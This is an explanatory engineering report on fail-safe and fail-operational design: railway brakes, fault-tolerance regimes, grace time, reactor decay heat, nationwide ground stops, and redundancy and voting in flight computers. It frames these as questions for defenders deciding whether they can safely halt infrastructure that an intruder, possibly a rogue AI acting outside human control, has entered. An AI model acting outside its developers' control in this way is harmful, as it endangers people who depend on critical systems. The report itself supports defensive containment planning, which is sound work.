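# Systems that cannot be stopped safely: fail-safe and fail-operational design

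## What fail-safe, fail-operational and safe state mean

Fail-safe and fail-operational design are two ways to prepare a system for the failure of one of its parts. A fail-safe system stops working and settles into a condition that harms nobody, as when a fault in railway signalling turns every signal red. A fail-operational system keeps working through the fault, because stopping would itself do harm. Aircraft in flight, ventilators that breathe for patients, and the controls that hold an electricity grid at its frequency all have to keep working in this way. For most of its history, the distinction concerned the designers of brakes and autopilots. It now also concerns anyone who defends infrastructure against intruders, including a rogue AI, which here means an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Switching off the computers an intruder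 has entered is a simple remedy only if the equipment those computers run can stop safely.

### The air brake and the flight controls

George Westinghouse built two versions of his railway brake. In the first, from 1869, a compressor on the locomotive filled a tank with air. To brake, the driver opened a valve that sent the air through a pipe to a cylinder under each carriage, where a piston pressed the brake shoes against the wheels. The brakes needed air pressure in the pipe to work, so a burst hose disabled them. Railway Wonders of the World, a popular history of the railways, describes the worst case, in which a train broke in two, the hose couplings tore apart and all the air escaped.

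In 1873 Westinghouse reversed the arrangement. Each vehicle now carried its own air reservoir and a control valve, the "triple valve", and the pipe along the train stayed under pressure the whole time, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The brakes stay off while the pressure in the pipe is high. When it drops below the pressure in a vehicle's reservoir, the valve opens a path from the reservoir to the brake cylinder and the brakes go on. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. Air also escapes if a hose bursts or the train comes apart, so either fault stops the train before anyone has noticed it. In Britain, the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* allowed the Board of Trade to order companies to fit passenger trains with a brake "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action".

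All this depends on the fact that a stopped train endangers almost nobody when signals hold the other trains back.

If an aeroplane's flight controls stop responding in cruise, no spring or store of compressed air can bring it to a safe state, and the designer has no safe default position to choose for the control surfaces. Regulators therefore require that the aeroplane can keep flying after a failure. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires manufacturers to show that an aeroplane is capable of "continued safe flight and landing" after any single failure in the flight control system, with some stated exclusions, and without exceptional skill or strength from the pilot. The American rule, as it appeared in February 2026 on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations, also covers combinations of failures, unless the manufacturer has shown them to be extremely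 improbable. It applies to more than the main controls; *Control Systems—General* (2024), a guidance circular from the American regulator, the FAA, also lists trim, artificial feel and stability augmentation. Manufacturers meet the requirement with redundancy, including several flight-control computers where one would be enough if nothing failed.

### Faults, regimes and the function o(f)

Engineers used the word "fail-safe" for a long time without agreeing on what it meant. In *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T*, a British Rail Research paper, Peacock (1968) observed that even for railway brakes the quality had "never been precisely defined". Car makers had the same problem when they began to automate driving, since a highly automated car has no driver to act as the fallback. For *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann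 and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature and found many publications that used terms such as "fail-safe" without defining them, and others whose definitions overlapped or conflicted. Their taxonomy takes most of its basic vocabulary from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles.

The standard defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a system to fail, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. For example, a cracked hose is a fault that can lead to a failure in which the brake no longer responds, but good design can prevent this. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, and excludes damage to property or reputation. A safe state is therefore one in which the system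 poses no unreasonable risk, though it may still pose some risk. Somebody has to decide how much risk is unreasonable, and two people who set that threshold differently may disagree about whether a given system has a safe state at all.

Stolte and colleagues also separate what a system does from how well it does it. Nominal performance is how well the system is expected to work without a fault, and available performance is how well it can still work after one. For example, a car that can steer only gently after a fault still has its steering function, but at reduced performance.

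Now let f stand for a combination of faults present at the same time, which may be a single fault or several. The taxonomy assigns each combination a value o(f):

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function;
- o(f) = 0 if the system is in a safe state and does not provide its function;
- o(f) = −1 in every other case.

Where o(f) is 1, a comparison of available with nominal performance completes the classification. The possible results, which the authors call fault tolerance regimes, are these:

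| Regime | Fault present? | Function | Performance | o(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | no | provided | at least nominal | 1 |
| Fail-operational | yes | provided | at least nominal | 1 |
| Fail-degraded | yes | provided | below nominal | 1 |
| Fail-safe | yes | given up | none | 0 |
| Fail-unsafe | yes | provided or lost, without a safe state | any | −1 |

The "limp home" mode of a combustion engine, which lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed, is a fail-degraded response. The automatic air brake gives a train a fail-safe response to a burst hose. Besides sudden stops, the value −1 covers systems that have stopped working in a dangerous place and systems that are still running but have become dangerous to the people around them.

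### Steering with two motors

Stolte and colleagues apply the scheme to a steer-by-wire system, in which electronics alone set the angle of the road wheels. A control unit calculates how much turning force (torque) the steering needs and divides it between two electric motors, A and B. Both motors push on the same steering rack, so their torques add up. Stolte and colleagues keep the example simple by assuming that the control unit itself is fail-operational.

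Motor A develops a fault, f_A, and its protective mechanism puts it into a torque-free state, in which it can no longer help to steer. Considered alone, the motor no longer performs its function and is in a defined condition, so o_A(f_A) = 0 and the motor is fail-safe for this fault. Whether the car is safe depends on motor B.

Some invented numbers make the cases easier to see. Say the car needs up to 10 units of torque in either direction.

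If motor B can supply 10 units by itself, the steering meets its full requirement. The value for the steering system is 1, performance is still nominal, and the system is fail-operational. If B can supply only 6 units, the steering works at less than nominal performance and the system is fail-degraded. The paper states that this second result holds only if 6 units are enough to operate the car safely, perhaps at a lower speed. It does not work through a case where B supplies too little for safe operation, but the result follows from its definitions. If B can supply only 1 unit and the car is entering a bend on a motorway, the value is −1 and the steering is fail-unsafe.

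Motor A stops producing torque in all three cases, and the effect on the car depends on the size of the other motor. The drawback of the fail-operational version is that its two full-sized motors can produce twice the torque the car needs when both are working.

Engineers call a component fail-silent if it stops giving output when a fault occurs, instead of giving wrong output. Stolte and colleagues leave the term out of their taxonomy. They object that the literature never separates it sharply from "fail-safe", and that complete silence is hard to imagine, because the sudden absence of a signal that other parts expect continuously is itself information. The term is still useful for components, because a silent part is much easier to work around than one that gives wrong output. If motor A had pushed hard to the left instead of going slack, motor B would have had to use its torque to cancel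 A's before it could steer. With two motors of 10 units each, B would have had no torque left for steering.

### A regime belongs to a fault as well as to a system

The same two motors can therefore be fail-operational for one fault and fail-unsafe for another. Stolte and colleagues conclude that a system has a regime only with respect to a particular combination of faults. To call a whole system fail-operational without qualification, one would have to know every combination that can occur and show that the system handles each one. With 20 distinct faults, there are more than a million combinations. Car makers usually consider only one fault at a time, which makes the task manageable but leaves simultaneous faults outside the claim. Even within that range, one fault that the designers did not cover is enough to invalidate the label. Stolte and colleagues concede that real systems may not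 break down neatly into countable faults, and that nobody had yet tested the definitions in the series development of a safety-critical product.

The air brake has gaps of this sort, although ASME, in naming it an engineering landmark, credited it with stopping the train after any reduction in pressure. A slow leak from the pipe does not trigger the emergency braking that a burst hose would. A driver who brakes repeatedly without letting the reservoirs refill is left with little air for braking. If a shunter forgets to open the cock between two carriages, the brakes behind it do not respond to the driver. "Fail-safe" correctly describes how the brake responds to a burst hose or a parted train, but the term is misleading if it suggests that no fault can cause a runaway.

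Regimes also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. In a second example from Stolte and colleagues, the main software of an automated car plans the normal route and keeps an emergency path ready. A separate system called Safe Halt can stop the car along that path, using its own obstacle detection. If the main software fails and can no longer keep the car safe, its value is −1. Safe Halt then stops the car at the place chosen in advance, so the value for the automated driving system as a whole is 0. The whole system is fail-safe even though one part of it is unsafe. However, the component that switches from the normal path to the emergency path has to be fail-operational, because otherwise the stop never happens. Many systems that can stop safely contain some small part that must keep working until the stop is complete.

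### Where the safe state lies

A controller is the computer or person that steers a physical process. The function is what the process delivers. In a ventilator, the controller is a small computer and the function is the patient's breathing. People easily confuse the two because the function often stops when the controller does.

Hermann Kopetz, a computer scientist who works on real-time systems, observed that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer that controls it, a point that Stolte and colleagues take up. A railway signalling computer can respond to its own failure by turning every signal red, because trains can stop. A computer that controls an aeroplane's control surfaces has no comparable response, however good it is, because an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air.

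If the controlled object has a safe state, the computer must above all detect its own errors. A simple external device such as a watchdog can help, by forcing the equipment into its safe state if the computer does not send a signal at fixed intervals. A computer that often hangs then makes the equipment annoying to use but not dangerous. If the object has no safe state, detecting the error is not enough, because something must keep controlling the object.

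Whether a state is safe depends as much on the surroundings as on the system itself. An automated car that pulls over after a fault may be safe on a wide shoulder, though other road users may still have to adapt to it. The car industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the condition a vehicle brings itself into when it cannot finish a trip. Some standards equate this with a safe state, but Stolte and colleagues do not, because a car can do its best and still stop where the risk is unacceptable. In their own example, they presume that the stopping place is safe and say that proving it needs further research.

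### Having no safe state to fall back on

In some systems, no state without the function is safe, so every combination of faults that ends the function gives −1, and none gives 0. The phrase "no safe state to fall back on" means only that such a system is unsafe whenever it loses the function.

Whether a state is safe depends on the situation. An aeroplane parked at the gate is safe without working flight controls, but one in cruise is not, because the crew needs them to descend and land. The test is therefore whether the system can reach a safe state from its current situation by giving up the function. If not, the system must keep the function working until it can do without it.

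A system with no safe state cannot be fail-safe, but it does not always have to keep working at full strength after a fault. It can be either fail-operational or fail-degraded, and the choice often depends on cost. An aeroplane that responds sluggishly but can still land is in a fail-degraded condition, with the value 1.

Engineers also have to judge whether a state is safe at the level where people depend on the function. Losing torque from one steering motor is not dangerous if a second motor can do the work, but losing both at speed is. Finally, the harm may not be immediate. Engineers call the interval between the loss of a function and the first serious harm the grace time, and it ranges from moments to days depending on the system. A state that is tolerable for an hour and lethal after a day is not safe to remain in, but it may leave time for repairs.

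### Differences in usage

Engineering fields define these terms differently, and the most consequential difference is over "fail-operational". Kopetz applies it to systems that maintain a minimal level of service after a failure. Stolte and colleagues would call many of these fail-degraded, since they reserve "fail-operational" for systems that maintain at least nominal performance. Their survey also found that some automotive authors expect a fail-operational car to keep a core function just long enough to reach a defined state, while others expect it to continue the journey. In *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0*, a more recent review, Tordeux, Julitz and colleagues (2024) use the term in the strict sense of full functionality without degradation.

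The meaning of "fail-safe" also varies. Stolte and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses it for a component whose failure leads directly to a safe condition, and only for a stated kind of failure and situation. NASA uses the term more loosely, for a system that can either end an operation safely after a failure or keep some control over it. Möller and Hansson, who write on nuclear safety, even use it for a system designed not to fail.

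The rest of this report uses the terms in their strict senses. A fail-operational system keeps its function at full performance and stays safe when a given fault occurs. A fail-degraded system does the same at reduced performance. A fail-safe system gives up the function and goes to a safe state, where safety is judged for the system and its surroundings together. Kopetz's broader sense had a practical basis, because people who depend on a function care first whether it continues and only then how well.

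### Containment as a deliberate fault

Containment means stopping an intruder from spreading or acting, by isolating or halting what it runs on. In the terms of the taxonomy, a defender who does this introduces a fault on purpose, because a running controller stops or no longer receives data from outside. The consequences depend on the value o(f) for that fault. If it is 0, the equipment goes to its safe state and the defender can take days to examine the machines, though output is lost. If it is 1, another controller takes over and the function continues during the work. If it is −1, the pause itself injures people. Waiting may be no better, since an intruder who controls a controller can also put the system at −1 while everything appears to run. Defenders can therefore pause a fail-safe plant, even hastily and on thin evidence. In a system with no safe state, they first need another means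 of control, prepared before the intruder arrived.

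## Three tests of whether stopping is safe

It is hard to tell by looking at switched-off equipment whether halting it gives the value 0 or −1. An aeroplane at the gate, a reactor with its control rods in and a car standing at the kerb all seem harmless, yet people can get hurt while the system is reaching that state, hours after it gets there, or because they are nearby. A stopped state is safe only if it passes three tests. The system must be able to reach it without using the function that is being switched off. The state must last without further help. It must also be safe for other people, even when many similar systems stop at once.

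Engineers have included parts of these tests in their definitions. According to the survey by Stolte and colleagues, Kopetz counts a real-time system as fail-safe only if it can identify a safe state and reach it quickly. Some automotive authors add that the system must then stay in that state until a further step, such as an external reset, releases it. Thorn and colleagues define the safe state of an automated car as one in which "the vehicle and occupants are safe", which leaves out other road users.

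### Reaching the ground

An airliner's safe state is on the ground, and an airliner in cruise needs its flight controls to get there. In busy airspace it also needs air traffic controllers. The 9/11 Commission's *staff statement 17* describes their job as maintaining a safe distance between airborne aircraft. A country can safely stop air traffic control once its airspace is empty, but it needs controllers to clear the airspace first.

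The United States had to do so on the day of the attacks. Dwyre's *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021) gives the sequence from the records of the FAA, which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. After two hijacked planes hit the World Trade Center, the FAA issued the first national ground stop, an order that keeps aircraft from taking off. A third plane hit the Pentagon at 9:37 a.m., and shortly afterwards the FAA ordered all aircraft in the air, more than 4,500 of them, to land at the nearest airport as soon as practical. By 12:16 p.m. the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights.

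On those figures, about 30 aircraft a minute landed or left the airspace for two and a half hours. AIN (2007), an aviation trade publication, puts the last civilian landing later, at 2:07 p.m. All the aircraft landed without incident, according to *FAA Awareness*, an account published in the Rutgers Law Review. During those hours the country probably needed its air traffic controllers more than on an ordinary morning, because thousands of crews were heading for airports they had not planned to use. It also needed Canada's help. AIN reports that flights inbound over the ocean diverted there, and that Canada soon closed its own airspace as well. Some control had to continue even then, because the FAA still released medical, military and law-enforcement flights and gave each one its own radar code.

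The ground stop of 13 November 2026 was a smaller measure. According to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the technical problem behind it started at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Air traffic controllers began receiving inconsistent radar and communications data, and the agency held departures at every airport in the country. IBTimes UK's *Why Is There a Nationwide Ground Stop Today?* (2026) reported that aircraft already in the air could continue to their destinations.

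Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said about 3,500 aircraft were airborne at the time. *Why the FAA Ordered the Biggest US Ground Stop Since 9/11* (Sunny K S, 2026) reports that controllers kept handling them while almost nothing new took off. By 7:05 p.m. the data firm Cirium had counted 827 diversions, with 670 aircraft returning to their departure airports and 157 landing elsewhere. When Duffy briefed reporters, fewer than 400 aircraft remained in US airspace. Departures resumed shortly after 8 p.m.

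A ground stop reduces the number of aircraft that depend on air traffic control, but those already in the air still need it. The FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)*, from the agency's rules for managing traffic, prescribes the measure when a facility cannot provide its services and to prevent long periods of holding in the air. Aircraft can wait at the gate indefinitely, but holding in the air uses up their fuel.

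The method worked in November because the network failed only in part. Duffy said controllers never completely lost radar or communications and were able to land thousands of aircraft, according to Financial Express' *US FAA ground stop*. If they had lost both, the order would still have protected the passengers at the gates, but the crews of the 3,500 aircraft in the air would have had to find runways and keep clear of one another with far less help.

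No one yet knew what had gone wrong. Financial Express reported that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin knew of nothing that pointed to a cyberattack or a rogue AI, though investigators had not ruled out either. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* sets out the preliminary explanation that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress nearly three weeks later. A contractor's technician in Arkansas had tried to connect a new router to a fibre-optic line without knowing that the line was faulty. He forced the configuration through, and a flood of signals spread from a backup copper line across the network. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) notes that officials have reported no evidence of malicious AI. Anyone who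 has to contain an intruder will probably also have to decide whether to stop the system long before they know the cause.

### A reactor after shutdown

A nuclear reactor can reach its stopped state easily. The control rods drop into the core and absorb neutrons, and the chain reaction ends within seconds. But the radioactive atoms left behind by earlier fissions keep decaying whatever the operators do, and their decay heats the fuel.

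Engineers estimate this decay heat with a formula that they usually name after Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner. Homo Deus Lab's *Decay Heat Simulator*, an online teaching tool, gives it in this form:

P(t) = 0.066 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the power at which the reactor ran, T is how long it ran and t is the time since shutdown, with both times in seconds. The first term falls slowly because the fuel contains a mixture of substances, and the long-lived ones remain after those with short half-lives have quickly decayed. The second term corrects for the reactor's limited running time, because it has built up less long-lived material than a reactor that had run forever.

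If a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 MW has run for a year, or 31,536,000 seconds, then one hour after shutdown t is 3,600. The first term is 0.194 and the second is 0.032, so the bracket is about 0.163. Multiplying by 0.066 gives 0.0107, so the reactor still produces heat at just over 1 per cent of full power, or 32 MW.

The formula is an approximation, and other sources give higher values. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a section from a US Department of Energy handbook, uses round figures of 7 per cent immediately after shutdown, about 2 per cent within the first hour and 1 per cent within the first day. The table shows both methods applied to the same reactor.

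| Time since shutdown | Share of full power (formula) | Heat (formula) | Heat (Engineering Library's shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 192 MW | 210 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW | 60 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW | 30 MW |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4 MW | not given |

After a day the two methods differ by a factor of two. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, puts the heat below 1 per cent by then, which is consistent with both. The origin of the formula is also uncertain, because Argonne National Laboratory checked the papers by Way and Wigner that a standard reference cites for it, and neither appears to contain it. Anyone planning the cooling of a real reactor needs a more detailed calculation, or at least the higher figures. By every estimate, a reactor that has been off for a day still produces megawatts of heat.

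Without cooling, that heat raises the core's temperature until the fuel melts, according to *Calculation Of Decay Heat*, from the same handbook. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when an earthquake struck, but the tsunami that followed disabled most of the power supply for their cooling. The fuel in three reactors melted, and hydrogen from the overheated cores exploded in the reactor buildings.

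Whether a reactor can stop safely therefore depends on the function. It can stop generating electricity in seconds, and the surrounding grid will usually cope with the loss of one plant, but cooling must continue. Fuel that has been removed from the reactor also needs cooling, so a plant that has generated nothing for months may still have a cooling system that must keep running.

The automatic air brake has a milder form of the same weakness, because the compressed air that holds a stopped train slowly leaks away. Railways therefore secure parked trains with handbrakes, which need no air.

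### Bystanders, and many stops at once

A vehicle that can reach its stopped state and stay in it indefinitely may still injure somebody on the way there. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and came to a halt. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about six metres before it stopped again.

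Car engineers would say that the robotaxi was seeking a minimal risk condition, which is meant for trips that a vehicle cannot finish. Stolte and colleagues quote a definition from ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, in which the vehicle reaches this condition through a "minimal risk manoeuvre" to lower the risk of a crash. The definition sets no upper limit on the risk that remains, and it mentions only the risk of a crash. The robotaxi had already crashed, and any further movement would endanger the pedestrian.

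After most collisions, pulling over is sensible, because a car that blocks a lane can cause another crash. The Cruise car had stopped, but then moved to pull over and injured the woman further. To avoid this, it would have had to detect that she was there. How well a rule to stop or get out of the way works depends on how accurately the machine senses its surroundings, and a fault may have impaired that sensing too.

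The risk changes again when a whole fleet stops. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across large parts of the city, and driverless Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. So many cars sent requests at the same time that the replies were delayed.

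Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day 5 arrive each minute, and nobody waits. If a power cut raises the number to 30 a minute, only 50% more than the staff can answer, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are standing in the streets, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

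It is cautious for a single car to wait at a dark junction until a person has checked the scene, and other drivers can steer around it. When cars block many junctions during a power cut, the drivers behind them have nowhere to go, and some of them may be driving ambulances or fire engines. Even a careful safety assessment will miss this problem if it examines one vehicle at a time, because it assumes that everything around the vehicle still works.

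A ground stop has to pass this test as well. Financial Express reports nearly 10,000 cancelled flights by 11:30 p.m. on 13 November, which is a great nuisance but not harm in the sense of injury to people. However, the FAA let medical evacuations and aircraft with life-saving medicines continue, as Sunny K S reports, just as it had released medical flights in 2001. A halt without exceptions would have been simpler to order but would have put the patients at risk.

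### Grace time

The three tests have yes-or-no answers, but many real systems fall in between. A reactor without cooling and an aircraft in a holding pattern are both safe for a while. Grace time is the interval before the first serious harm.

Let G be the grace time, p the length of a pause and r the time it takes to get the function going again afterwards. The pause is safe if

p + r < G.

People easily forget the restart time, r. In September 2001 the FAA restarted air traffic after two days, "a little at a time", in the words of a memo that Dwyre quotes. If a plant has a grace time of eight hours and needs three hours to restart, investigators have five hours to look for an intruder before they must order the restart, whether or not they have found one.

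Decay heat provides a worked example of how G changes. Assume that the water around the fuel of the 3,000 MW reactor is already at boiling point and at atmospheric pressure, that 200 tonnes of it (an invented figure) can boil away before the fuel is in danger, and that nobody adds any. Turning that much water into steam takes about 450 gigajoules. If cooling fails at the moment of shutdown, the formula gives a grace time of a little over four hours. If it fails a day later, when the heat has fallen to 14 MW, the same water lasts about nine hours. After a month it lasts about 30 hours. The handbook's higher figures would give shorter times, and a real plant differs in many ways from this example, but the grace time would still be longer the later cooling failed. A defender who can keep the cooling running for the first day roughly doubles the time available for a later interruption.

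Fail-safe systems are at one end of a scale of grace time. A train stopped behind red signals with its handbrakes on has no fixed limit on its grace time, while a fly-by-wire airliner that loses all its flight controls has very little. Air traffic control falls between them, and its grace time depends on the number of aircraft in the air, their spacing and their fuel. Grace time can also differ between plants with the same equipment, and from day to day at the same plant.

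A grace time is the time until the first serious harm, so it depends on whoever is most vulnerable, and an average over everyone who uses a service will be too long. The estimate is also valid only if the rest of the world goes on as usual. An aircraft with an hour's fuel has an hour to find another runway only if the airports within reach can still take it, and on 11 September 2001 thousands of other aircraft needed one too. Anyone who uses a grace time to decide whether to halt a system should therefore take the low end of the estimate, and calculate it for the number of systems that will stop together.

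### "Everything can stop eventually"

One may object that the distinction disappears if one waits long enough, because every system can eventually reach a safe state. Aircraft land, patients recover or move to another hospital, and decay heat fades. If a city's water supply failed for good, the inhabitants could leave.

The premise is largely true, and engineers use it. Regulators allow a twin-engine airliner to fly far out over an ocean if it stays within a set flying time of an airport it could reach on one engine. The remaining engine has to run only until the aircraft has landed, which gives the designer a definite figure to meet. In some of the automotive papers surveyed by Stolte and colleagues, "fail-operational" likewise means that a system keeps working after a failure until it can stop safely.

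But the objection confuses the existence of a safe state with the ability to reach it by stopping. The 4,500 aircraft over the United States all had a safe state, the ground, and they reached it because the controllers, the pilots and the flight controls kept working. A safe landing two hours away does not help the people on board if the function ends now. A defender needs to know whether the time needed to reach a lasting safe state (D) is shorter than the grace time (G). If D is less than G, the defender can stop the function and use the remaining time to bring the system to rest by other means. If D is greater than G, something must deliver the function for at least the difference, perhaps at reduced performance.

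This makes the requirement less demanding than the phrase "cannot be stopped" suggests. If a hospital needs six hours to move its patients and its batteries last for two, it needs four more hours of power rather than an unlimited supply.

For some functions, though, D has no natural end. A person whose breathing muscles are permanently paralysed may need a ventilator for life. A city needs water for as long as people live in it, and evacuating it is dangerous, especially for the old and the sick. Its former residents would also still need water, so even if the deserted city could be called a safe state, another waterworks would have to supply them and could not stop either.

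## How a system keeps working through a fault

A city always needs water, but the pumps, wires and computers that deliver it all break eventually. The supply can continue only if something else takes over the work of whatever has broken. Engineers call this redundancy. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how manufacturers can show that an aeroplane's systems are safe, defines it as the presence of more than one independent means of doing a job. Adding a second means is easier than detecting when the first has failed and making sure that whatever broke the first does not also break the second.

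### Why two channels can stop and three can carry on

A channel is one complete path from a measurement through a calculation to a command. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a Boeing engineer's chapter on that aircraft's flight controls, distinguishes two classes of fault, in which a component either goes dead, for instance because it loses power, or stays active and gives wrong output. A dead channel is easy to recognise, and one spare is enough to replace it.

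Wrong output is more troublesome. Bartley's example is a radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground, which shows 500 feet when the aeroplane is at 200. With only one altimeter on board, nothing would reveal the error. If a second one shows 200, at least one of them must be wrong, but the two readings don't show which. The only cautious response is to use neither. That is good enough for railway signals, which can all turn red as soon as two processors disagree, but an aeroplane close to the ground still needs a height reading.

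Suppose a third altimeter shows 201 feet. Two readings now nearly agree, so the computer can outvote the odd one. The 777's computers do this by taking the middle value, here 201. An average would be 300 feet, about 100 feet off because of the faulty instrument. If only one instrument is faulty, the middle value is either a correct reading or between two correct readings.

After the computers vote out one of three altimeters, two remain. If these disagree by more than a preset amount, the computers discard both, according to Bartley. A system with three channels can therefore keep a function working through one such fault, but loses it at the second.

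Engineers can also arrange four channels as two self-checking pairs. The channels in each pair constantly compare their results, and the pair stops sending output if they disagree. If the first pair stops, the second, which has been running alongside it, takes over, and nobody has to work out which channel was wrong. Two fail-silent pairs together thus form a fail-operational system. *Digital fail operational automatic flight control system utilizing redundant dissimilar data processing* (Yount, 1986), a patent held by the avionics maker Sperry, describes a similar autopilot with two independent subsystems that each contain a two-channel computer.

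### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each channel fails with probability 0.01 per mission, independently of the others, so it works with probability R = 0.99.

A comparing pair delivers its function only while both channels work. If each channel has a probability R = 0.99 of working through a mission, the probability that both do is R² = 0.9801. The pair therefore stops in about 2 per cent of missions, twice as often as a single channel would, but the second channel protects against wrong output. An error gets through only if both channels fail in the same mission, which happens once in 10,000 missions, and are wrong in the same way at the same time.

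A voting triple works if all three channels work, or if any two do. There are three ways to choose the channel that fails, so the probability is

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

For R = 0.99, the triple's reliability is 0.9997, so it fails in about 0.03 per cent of missions. Two self-checking pairs lose the function only if both stop, which happens in about 0.04 per cent of missions (0.0199²).

The formula also shows that voting helps only if R is above 0.5. At 0.5, the triple is as reliable as a single channel, and below that it is less reliable. Since a channel becomes less likely to survive the longer it runs, voting is useful only while the mission is short compared with the life of a channel. An airliner lands after some hours, and mechanics can replace a failed computer overnight, but a waterworks runs continuously, so its operators have to be able to replace one channel while the others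 run.

### When one cause disables several channels

Those figures all assume that the channels fail independently. The FAA circular lists many reasons they might not, including a local fire, the loss of a power supply, a faulty sensor that feeds several systems, and maintenance mistakes. In a common-cause failure, a single cause like these disables several redundant parts at once.

If 10 per cent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all the channels together, the probability of 0.01 splits into 0.001 for the common cause and 0.009 for the channel's own failures. The three-channel system fails if the common cause occurs or if at least two channels fail independently. Independent failures of at least two channels have a probability of about 0.00024. The total probability of failure is about 0.12 per cent, four times the earlier figure, and the common cause accounts for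 four-fifths of it.

| Arrangement | Function lost, all failures independent | Function lost, 10% common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1% | 1% |
| Comparing pair | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Voting triple | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Two self-checking pairs | 0.04% | 0.13% |
| Five channels with a majority vote | 0.001% | 0.10% |

The slight improvement in the comparing pair is misleading. If the common cause makes both channels wrong in the same way, their outputs match, so the pair keeps delivering wrong output.

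Adding channels helps much less than one might expect. With independent failures, going from three channels to five makes the loss of the function about 30 times rarer. With the common cause it removes less than a fifth of the losses, because no number of copies gets below 0.1 per cent. If the designers keep three channels and reduce the common-cause share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the figure falls to about 0.04 per cent. (The 10 per cent is only an assumption. Real shares differ between systems and are hard to measure, because the events are rare.)

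This is why designers use dissimilar hardware and software, such as processors of different makes and programs built with different compilers. A design fault in one processor is then unlikely to be present in the others. In a system with two self-checking pairs, if both pairs combine a processor of type A with one of type B, a design fault in A makes the processors within each pair disagree, and both pairs go silent together. No wrong output gets through, but the function is lost. To keep the function, the pairs must also differ from each other. Yount claims this stronger property for his design, which is meant to stay operational after a first "generic" failure, one common to all copies of a design.

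Dissimilar channels still share a specification. If it is wrong, every program that implements it correctly contains the same mistake, so the FAA includes requirements errors among the sources of common-cause failure.

### One in a billion

Under the FAA's rule for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. When manufacturers calculate the probability of such a failure, the FAA expects it to be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The limit is about one in 10 million for "hazardous" failures, which may kill a small number of people, and one in 100,000 for "major" ones.

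The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 different catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which allowed each condition one occurrence per billion hours. Although the figure rests on round estimates, the FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. The FAA warns that a calculation below the limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

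In applying the ban on single failures, the FAA counts any set of failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A common cause that disables three computers therefore counts as a single failure, and with narrow exceptions, the manufacturer cannot excuse it by arguing that it is rare.

The FAA does not rely on the one-in-a-billion limit alone, because the calculated risk depends almost entirely on the assumption that failures are independent. For example, two channels might each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well within the limit. If only 1 per cent of their failures have a common cause, the chance rises to one in 10 million, a hundred times too high. No one can verify independence by counting double failures, since the whole fleet would have to fly for years to produce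 a handful.

Hidden failures also weaken redundancy, because a backup that has failed unnoticed cannot take over when it is needed. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate such failures where practical. For those that remain, it accepts a design in which the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can go unnoticed is at most 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check every 100 hours. The agency prefers automatic monitoring to checks by mechanics or crews.

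The FAA confusingly calls this approach its "fail-safe design concept". Its purpose is to keep the aeroplane flying, so under stricter definitions most of the resulting systems are fail-operational or fail-degraded.

### Nine lanes in the Boeing 777

In the 777, Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, computers and electrical signals replace most of the cables between the pilots and the control surfaces. The airplane has three primary flight computers, each with three processing units, or lanes. All nine lanes calculate the same commands.

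Voting takes place at two levels. Inside each computer, three lanes compare their results, and one of them transmits the commands. If one lane is wrong, the other two exclude it. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation magazine, the computer then works normally on two lanes and shuts down if another fails. The three computers also compare their commands, and each passes on the middle value, even if another computer calculated it. Because each computer does its own voting, there is no separate voter whose failure could spoil the result. Four other electronic units turn the commands into signals for the actuators, the hydraulic devices that move the control surfaces.

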